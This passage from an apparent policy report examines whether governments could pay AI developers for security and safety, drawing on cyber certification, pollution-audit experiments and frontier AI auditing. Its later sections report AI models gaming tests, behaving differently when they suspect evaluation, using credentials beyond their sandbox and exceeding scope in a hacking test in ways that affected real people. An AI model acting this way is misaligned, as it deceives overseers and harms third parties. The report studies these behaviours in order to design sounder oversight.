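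But certified organizations get their policy free, while the others presumably had to buy theirs. A company that pays for cyber insurance may expect to need it. The free policy also covers only £25,000 of losses, and some certified organizations told Pye Tait's interviewers that they already had larger policies elsewhere. If they claimed on those after an attack, the insurer providing the free policy might never hear about it. Both effects would make certified organizations look safer than they are.

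### Could careful applicants explain the gap?

Differences in which companies choose to get certified could alone produce a 92 percent gap in claims. Suppose careful companies have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 15 percent chance, and certification changes neither. If only careful companies apply, certified companies will make claims less often than uncertified ones.

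1. Among 1,000 certified companies, all careful, 10 make a claim.
2. Among 1,000 uncertified companies, 200 are careful and 800 are careless. The careful ones make 2 claims and the careless ones make 120, for a total of 122.
3. Ten claims is 92 percent fewer than 122.

If the government then paid all 1,000 uncertified companies to get a certificate, and they did so without improving their security, the total number of claims would stay at 132. The claim rate among certified companies would rise from 1 percent to 6.6 percent, because all 2,000 companies would now be certified.

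Organizations seem to differ in lasting ways. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews many of the same businesses and charities more than once. Of those that reported a harmful incident at their first interview, 57 percent reported another at their second, compared with 16 percent of those that had first reported no incident. Some of this gap probably reflects size and how well each organization detects attacks. Still, a comparison between organizations that chose to get certified and those that didn't could easily pick up differences that existed before anyone applied for a certificate.

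Certified organizations also say they would have taken most of the precautions anyway. Pye Tait asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme. Average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait warns that people may overestimate what they would have done, so these answers may understate the scheme's effect.

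Many applicants don't certify entirely by choice, though. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, and an earlier evaluation found that organizations mostly certified because a contract or a customer demanded it. A company that certifies to win a contract may be no more careful than its competitors. If so, self-selection would be a weaker explanation for the gap, but differences between free and purchased insurance could still help explain it.

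Reported incidents show nearly the opposite pattern from claims. In one survey that Pye Tait cites, 50 percent of certified organizations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24 percent of organizations that had never held a certificate. Certified organizations may simply notice more attacks. Attacks can also lead organizations to improve their security. In the longitudinal survey, organizations that had suffered a harmful incident adopted all five Cyber Essentials controls 2.5 times as often as they dropped them, compared with 1.1 times for organizations with no incident.

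### What the official evaluation measured

Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count successful attacks, because they may be infrequent and victims may not disclose them. Eighty-two percent of the holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. However, certifying companies had sent the survey to their own customers. Pye Tait also lacked the time and resources to check in detail how similar the two groups were. The evaluation therefore gives good evidence that users like the scheme, but much weaker evidence that it prevents breaches.

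Some of the organizations also use the certificate to manage the risk from their suppliers. When Pye Tait asked these organizations whether they had seen fewer incidents since doing so, 8 percent said yes, 35 percent said no and 57 percent found it too difficult to say.

St James's Place, a UK financial company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. In NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025), a brochure promoting the scheme, the company's head of cybersecurity reports about 80 percent fewer security incidents and credits the controls. This figure is separate from the insurance figure. Because the company asked the whole network, the result depends less on which businesses would have volunteered. But the company reported the result itself, had no comparison group, and may have made other changes at the same time.

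The government has also paid for certification directly, giving 554 small organizations in sectors such as charity and law free help to reach the Plus level. Comparing their later breaches with those of similar organizations that did not get the help would show whether paying for certification reduces breaches, but the brochure includes no such comparison. It reports that only 1.1 percent of applicants for the basic certificate fail. This could be because applicants fix their problems before they submit, as the scheme encourages, or because the assessment is easy to pass.

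### Which security measures go with fewer breaches?

A certificate can't prevent many breaches if the controls it requires don't work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies from universities, insurers and security companies, and compared security controls by how strongly they were associated with fewer incidents at real organizations. Reducing the attack surface, meaning the number of ways into a system from outside, had the strongest association, followed by installing security updates quickly.

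The insurance broker Marsh supplied some of the clearest numbers by comparing companies' answers about their security with their insurance claims.

| Control | Times less likely to make a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off features nobody needs | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
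| Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication came last of the 11 controls Marsh tested, yet Microsoft found that it cut the risk of losing control of an individual account by 99 percent. The review suggests that companies may apply it to only some accounts, leaving the others open to attack. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers. The review concludes more broadly that how well an organization carries out a control matters more than whether it has one.

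Any payment tied to a checklist can reward companies that follow it inconsistently. Two companies could both have a policy of installing updates within 14 days, as Cyber Essentials requires, but one might follow it on every machine while the other misses one, which is all an attacker needs. A payer could instead use outside scans to measure how quickly companies install updates throughout the year, although these scans cover only internet-facing systems.

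According to the review, requiring specific controls probably wouldn't reduce risk, and public spending on shared resources would be a better approach. One such resource is the US government's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which helps every organization decide what to fix first.

The best-known technical result for Cyber Essentials comes from a desk exercise. Researchers imagined four companies and sampled 200 real software flaws, of which 137 affected at least one company. They judged that the scheme's controls would deal fully with 69 percent of these and at least partly with 98.5 percent. According to the review, the real figure is probably well below this. The exercise assumed that companies install updates on time, and it chose flaws at random, whereas attackers only ever exploit about 5 percent of flaws and choose the ones that suit them.

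Selection also affects the evidence on individual controls. In one study, 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of victims without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't obviously help a company recover its files, but companies that use it probably also tend to keep better backups and plan for emergencies. A certificate could likewise predict fewer breaches because well-run companies are more likely to have one, even if the controls it requires did nothing.

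A company's size can also distort comparisons of security records. Among companies that host websites, differences in size explained 71 percent of the variation in criminal abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of measures of security explained only another 3 percent. A large AI developer with good security might similarly suffer more attacks than a small, careless one, and a payer that compared their records without adjusting for size would reward the wrong company.

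### ISO 27001 and other certificates

Larger companies often hold a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organization manages its security risks. ICAEW estimates that certification costs around £6,000 for the smallest businesses and £30,000 for large ones. Cloud and software companies often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses their controls, and businesses that handle card payments follow a standard called PCI DSS. There is little published evidence that any of these reduces breaches, and the 2024 review ranks individual controls rather than certificates.

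Researchers have studied what investors think of certificates more often than whether certificates predict fewer breaches. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that share prices tended to rise after 145 Cyber Essentials awards and fall after 76 ISO 27001 awards. These price changes don't show that Cyber Essentials, the cheaper certificate, makes companies safer. It also lets a company bid for government contracts, and investors may suspect that a company sought a certificate because it had suffered a breach it didn't disclose.

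*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) examined more directly how compliance relates to security, using data from 243 US hospitals. Among hospitals with mature security operations, it found that compliance had no effect on actual security, although breaches reduced compliance. If frontier developers resemble those hospitals, paying them to meet a standard they have nearly reached would do little to improve their security.

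### What happens when certification earns money?

US hospitals later provided a test with money at stake. The federal government set aside roughly $20 billion for hospitals and other healthcare providers that made "meaningful use" of certified electronic health records, according to NetDiligence, a cyber risk company. To qualify, a hospital had to formally declare, or attest, that it met standards that included protecting patients' data.

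Kwon and Johnson's *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) compared data breaches at hospitals that attested and hospitals that didn't. The study matched hospitals that were similarly likely to attest, given their characteristics. It then compared how breaches changed over time in the two groups, so that a hospital that had always been safer would not count as a success for the program.

| Type of breach | Change at hospitals that attested |
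|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer at first, with no further improvement the next year |
| Accidental, by staff | More at first, fewer later |
| Deliberate, by staff | No link found |

This is the best evidence here that a subsidized certificate can still go along with better security. The improvement appeared in keeping outsiders out, where a technical standard might be expected to help most. A rule about software can do little to stop a nurse with legitimate access from stealing records. The early rise in accidents may have come from staff learning new systems that made more data easier to expose.

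But the method can't adjust for unobserved differences between hospitals. A hospital might have hired a capable new head of technology who both completed the attestation and improved security. The government was also paying mainly for electronic records, with security as one requirement among many, so the study doesn't show what paying for security alone would have achieved. Because the gains against outsiders did not continue into the second year, a payer that renewed the same reward every year might have gotten most of the improvement from the first payment.

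When the standard for a certificate is weak, websites that hold it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without privacy seals, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4 percent of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than famous sites did, and TRUSTe did little to check whether applicants deserved one. Sites with a rival seal that had somewhat stricter requirements were more trustworthy than average.

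Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer attracts the applicants that the issuer should least want. Whether it would happen with AI safety payments depends on how much it costs to look safe without being safe. Suppose a careless developer would have to spend $8 million to meet a security standard properly, while a careful one would spend only $1 million to document what it already does. A $5 million payment would attract only the careful developer. A $9 million payment would attract both, and the careless developer would improve. But if $2 million of superficial changes could satisfy the auditor, the careless developer would accept even the $5 million payment, make those changes and keep the rest.

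For years, employers in Canadian provinces such as British Columbia and Alberta have been able to receive a rebate on their workers' compensation premiums if they pass an audit of their health and safety systems under the Certificate of Recognition program. Researchers at the University of British Columbia have found lower injury rates at certified companies than at uncertified ones. So certification can still identify safer employers even when they have a financial incentive to get certified.

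It is harder to tell how much of the difference the rebate caused, because employers choose whether to take part, and those with good safety systems can pass the audit most cheaply. The injury rates are also based on compensation claims, which employers have their own reasons to discourage. Still, the rebate depends on the audit, not the number of injuries, so it gives employers less reason to hide accidents than a bonus for a clean record would.

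### Security levels for protecting model weights

Cyber Essentials is meant for companies facing common criminals, but a frontier developer may also have to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence agencies. RAND's 2024 report therefore defined each of its five security levels by the kind of attack a developer at that level could probably stop, and gave a rough example of the attacker's resources for each.

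| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
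| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A payer learns much more from a security level than from a pass or fail. A government worried about criminal gangs could pay developers to reach SL3, and one worried about rival states could pay only for SL5. But the levels are based on expert judgment, and there is no record of attacks that a payer could use to check whether developers at SL4 have their weights stolen less often than developers at SL3.

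The evidence from ordinary companies is most useful for the lower levels, where the attackers are similar to those such companies face, and becomes less reliable as attackers improve. A study of Google accounts in the 2024 review found that asking users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94 percent of phishing attacks, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up a password, but only 76 percent of attacks aimed at particular people. A state that spends years targeting a single developer could look for weaknesses that never appear in insurance data.

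Waiting for a track record won't help much either. British organizations obtained 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), but there is still no good public estimate of how many breaches the scheme prevents. There are far fewer frontier developers. If five of them reached SL3 and the controls achieved nothing, leaving each with a 5 percent chance of losing its weights every year, there would still be a 36 percent chance of no thefts in four years.

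Governments could learn more by hiring people to try to break in. At SL3, a realistic attempt would need about ten professionals for several months and up to $1 million, which a program that pays developers tens of millions could afford. At SL5, it would need 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Testers could examine individual defenses at that level for much less, but governments would still have to rely on expert judgment about whether those defenses together would stop a determined state.

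## Who checks the claim, and who pays the checker?

In most industries, companies choose and pay the auditors who check their claims. An auditor that fails too many clients can expect to lose them to a more lenient competitor.

A subsidy gives both the developer and the auditor more to gain from leniency. Suppose a developer falls short of a security standard, and a pass would bring it $2 million in extra sales. Finding a lenient auditor is then worth up to $2 million to the developer. If the government adds a $20 million payment for passing, finding one is worth up to $22 million, and an auditor known for leniency can charge more.

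Credit ratings offer some evidence that the amount of business a checker could lose affects its findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

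### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing who picks and pays the auditor solves the problem. Since 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

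But plants hired and paid their own auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

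The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
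4. In the second year, the fund also rewarded accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29 percent of the time, and many of their false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not from more honest firms joining the program.

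The plants also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit. Accurate audits might have changed much less if plants had expected the regulator to ignore the results.

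The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If the fund only raised the fee, plants could still bribe their auditors, and if it only added re-checks, they would still seek out lenient ones. A randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work.

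### Which parts would work for AI?

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge the same fee to every developer that applies for a safety payment, and pay the auditor whether the developer passed or failed. It shouldn't take the auditor's pay out of the safety payment, because the auditor would then earn money only when the developer passed.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organizations can audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four organizations were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, the developer would know that its auditor would be one of the other two. Even so, taking away the developer's power to choose or dismiss its auditor would remove much of the pressure on the auditor to be lenient. A public body could choose the auditor and let the developer object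 only on grounds such as security or a conflict of interest.

Re-checks would have to cover individual tests, not whole companies. With six developers, re-auditing 20 percent would mean about one re-audit a year. But if each audit included 50 tests that another team could repeat, re-running 20 percent of them would give 60 comparisons a year. The second team would need equal access to the same version of the model. It could easily repeat a count of blocked attacks, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a company's managers take safety warnings seriously.

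An accuracy bonus would therefore make sense only for the repeatable tests. If it also covered matters of judgment, auditors could earn more by guessing what the second team would say. The threat to remove bad auditors would also be weaker than in Gujarat, because a government with only four qualified auditors might hesitate to lose one.

### What would an AI audit examine?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, would have auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would test a company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its models.

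Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, says that until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. But a model can cause serious harm while a company is still using it only internally, and the danger depends partly on how well staff monitor it. Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

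*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Access and evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Properties of a particular system | Whether the company as a whole is safe, or left something out | Best current practice |
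| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word | A broader picture of risks across the company | That the company isn't hiding something serious | Near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | That serious deception is impossible | Not yet feasible |
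| AAL-4 | The deepest access, with the fewest assumptions | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | That there are no dangers the company itself has missed | Not yet feasible |

Non-public information could include a model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

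An audit at any level can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold and treat the findings as expired once those conditions change. A government that paid for a whole year based on one audit could be paying for a system the developer had already replaced. Paying quarterly, and only if the audit still held, would reduce that risk.

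AAL-1 could justify a payment for a narrow claim that the auditor can test directly, such as the share of known attacks a released model blocks. It would be a poor basis for rewarding the protection of model weights. That protection depends on staff, buildings and computer networks throughout the company, so the auditor would have to rely heavily on what the developer says. Paying for it would make sense only at AAL-2 or above, and AAL-2 is the highest level auditors can currently aim for.

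Even at AAL-2, a developer might hide a weakness to earn the money. If the only penalty for getting caught were losing a $20 million payment, the developer would have nothing to lose by trying. The additional fine needed to deter this depends on how likely the auditor is to find the weakness. At a 30 percent chance, the fine would have to exceed about $47 million to make hiding the weakness unprofitable. At 80 percent, just over $5 million would be enough. Nobody knows the real chances for AI audits, but giving auditors deeper access should let a government rely less on severe penalties.

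### Who audits frontier developers now?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the White House published deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company must hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

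These commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then audit them. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but a payment tied to the accord's audits would still need those definitions.

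Anthropic and OpenAI had named several evaluators by mid-November. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
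|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Its conclusions, though Anthropic can remove confidential evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
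| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for its six-week review, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

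An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they can see more than the two sides have already agreed. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. In Gujarat, auditors didn't need to stay on good terms with the plants they audited, because someone else assigned the work.

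OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access falls short of employee level. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

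METR has already assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company had no veto over METR's conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

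Readers of that assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence. That may be acceptable for a public report, but a government paying millions of dollars based on an audit should see the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A payment program could similarly require the auditor to give its unredacted findings to the agency that pays.

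Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), a blogger, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

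A central fund would not remove personal or ideological ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. There are few specialists, though, and strict rules on past employment could exclude many of them.

### Government testers or private auditors?

Government testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, don't need developers as paying clients. Legislators can also give them a legal right to inspect, whereas a private evaluator can usually see only what its contract allows. But a government may want domestic AI companies to succeed, and an agency that runs a subsidy program will want to report good results. Testers would be more independent if they worked for a different agency from the one making the payments.

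*Frontier AI Auditing* favors a network of private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This nonprofit would be modeled on the body created by a 2002 law to oversee US financial auditors. That law did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had recommended it. It also left companies paying their own auditors, so copying it would improve supervision but leave the main conflict of interest in place.

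Private evaluators can start quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and METR's team had begun work by October 15. A new government inspectorate would need a budget, staff and probably legislation. But private teams are small. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, which is a problem for both private and government testers.

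Gujarat's court created private audits because inspections by the government regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, seemed to be failing. Private auditors did no better until the experiment changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. A government with only six developers to oversee could use private auditors for the main assessments and its own testers for the re-checks. Those testers would not be competing for the auditors' clients, and neither were the engineering colleges that did Gujarat's re-checks, which audited none of the plants in the study.

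## Can a developer pass the test without becoming safer?

A government can pay for safety it doesn't get even when the auditor is honest, because the auditor can only report how a system did in the test. Developers have at least four ways to improve that result without reducing the harm their systems do outside the test.

The simplest way for a developer to pass the test without becoming safer is to train its model on the test itself. *Reward Hacking* (2025), an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a model that found a similar shortcut on its own. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a program that could solve a broad category of math problems, and checked the program on four problems. It solved those four correctly but could not solve any others.

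A developer can also choose a favorable version or date. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. Even without special tuning, a developer can raise its score by testing several versions and submitting only the best result. If luck typically moves a score by about 3 points, a developer that tests ten equally safe versions can expect to gain between 4 and 5 points this way. A developer could also book the audit for the week before it adds a riskier feature.

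Developers may neglect whatever the test leaves out. In 2004, the UK began paying family doctors for meeting targets on some kinds of care. Tim Doran and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2011 that by the third year, care that earned no payment had fallen slightly below the level expected from earlier trends. An AI model can likewise improve on the measured fault but not on related ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the online researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Fable cheated about 10 percent of the time, versus 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus did. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this, but a payment for cheating less on those tasks would have rewarded the improvement even though the other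 faults remained.

Finally, a product can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Some American buyers had also received a $1,300 federal tax credit for choosing a cleaner car, so taxpayers had rewarded the false result.

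### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise when nobody is trying to game it, because more capable models do better on many kinds of test. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on general benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Results on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score.

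| Link with capability | What the benchmarks were meant to measure |
|---|---|
| Strong | Alignment (whether a model acts as intended), ways of supervising stronger models, truthfulness, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), weaponization risk |

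Customers still benefit if a model becomes more truthful because it is more capable. But the developer was going to build the more capable model anyway, so paying for the higher score would add little. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and the proportions may have changed since. In April 2026, Arbel still cited the link as a reason clear safety standards are hard to write.

A payer could reward only the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 points on a safety test. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 9 on the safety test, it beats the predicted gain of 8 by 1, so its developer would be paid for 1 point instead of 9. But with so few frontier models to base the prediction on, that point could easily be luck. A simpler approach is to pay only for tests whose scores are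 weakly linked to capability, such as those in which attackers adapt to the model.

### When the model suspects a test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, without anyone programming them to do so as Volkswagen's engineers did with their cars. A score can therefore mislead a payer even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic checks whether its models respect limits by running them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it has deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic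 says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same suspicion when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96 percent of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Part of the improvement in the sandbox may well be real, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 percent, and seems to act less often on suspicions that it is being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for transcripts in which awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found this in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema points out that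 Anthropic says very little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would have made otherwise.

In a small experiment on one task that tempts models to cheat, peralice measured the effect of adding a sentence at the start of some runs saying that the task was part of a benchmark of AI agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
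| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a government paid developers whose models cheated less than 10 percent of the time, Anthropic would be paid for Fable 5.2 only with the sentence included. The result probably also applies to Mythos 5.2, since *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model with different safeguards. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

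Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In research at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

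A payer therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Any correction would also go out of date quickly. Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

Even the organizations with the best access to AI models can disagree about what a good test result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of training or because they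 recognized that they were being tested. An agency that had promised to pay for such an improvement would have to decide whether to pay while that disagreement was unresolved.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. So a government would have good grounds to refuse payment when a model misbehaves in a test, but weaker grounds to pay when a model behaves well.

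Paying for good test behavior could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If one version behaves well only when it suspects a test, the developer might choose it without knowing why it scored so well. A fine for cheating wouldn't prevent this, because the developer didn't intend to cheat. Developers would also have less reason to look for test awareness or to admit finding it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes. A company with $20 million depending on its test scores might be less willing to publish that.

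### What would each defense cost?

Secret tests that change regularly are the best defense against training to the test. A fifth math problem would have exposed Claude 3.7's program. But test answers don't stay secret. Answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information online, have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and programmers' discussions, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. The government would have to keep paying experts to write new questions, and outsiders couldn't check the secret questions for mistakes.

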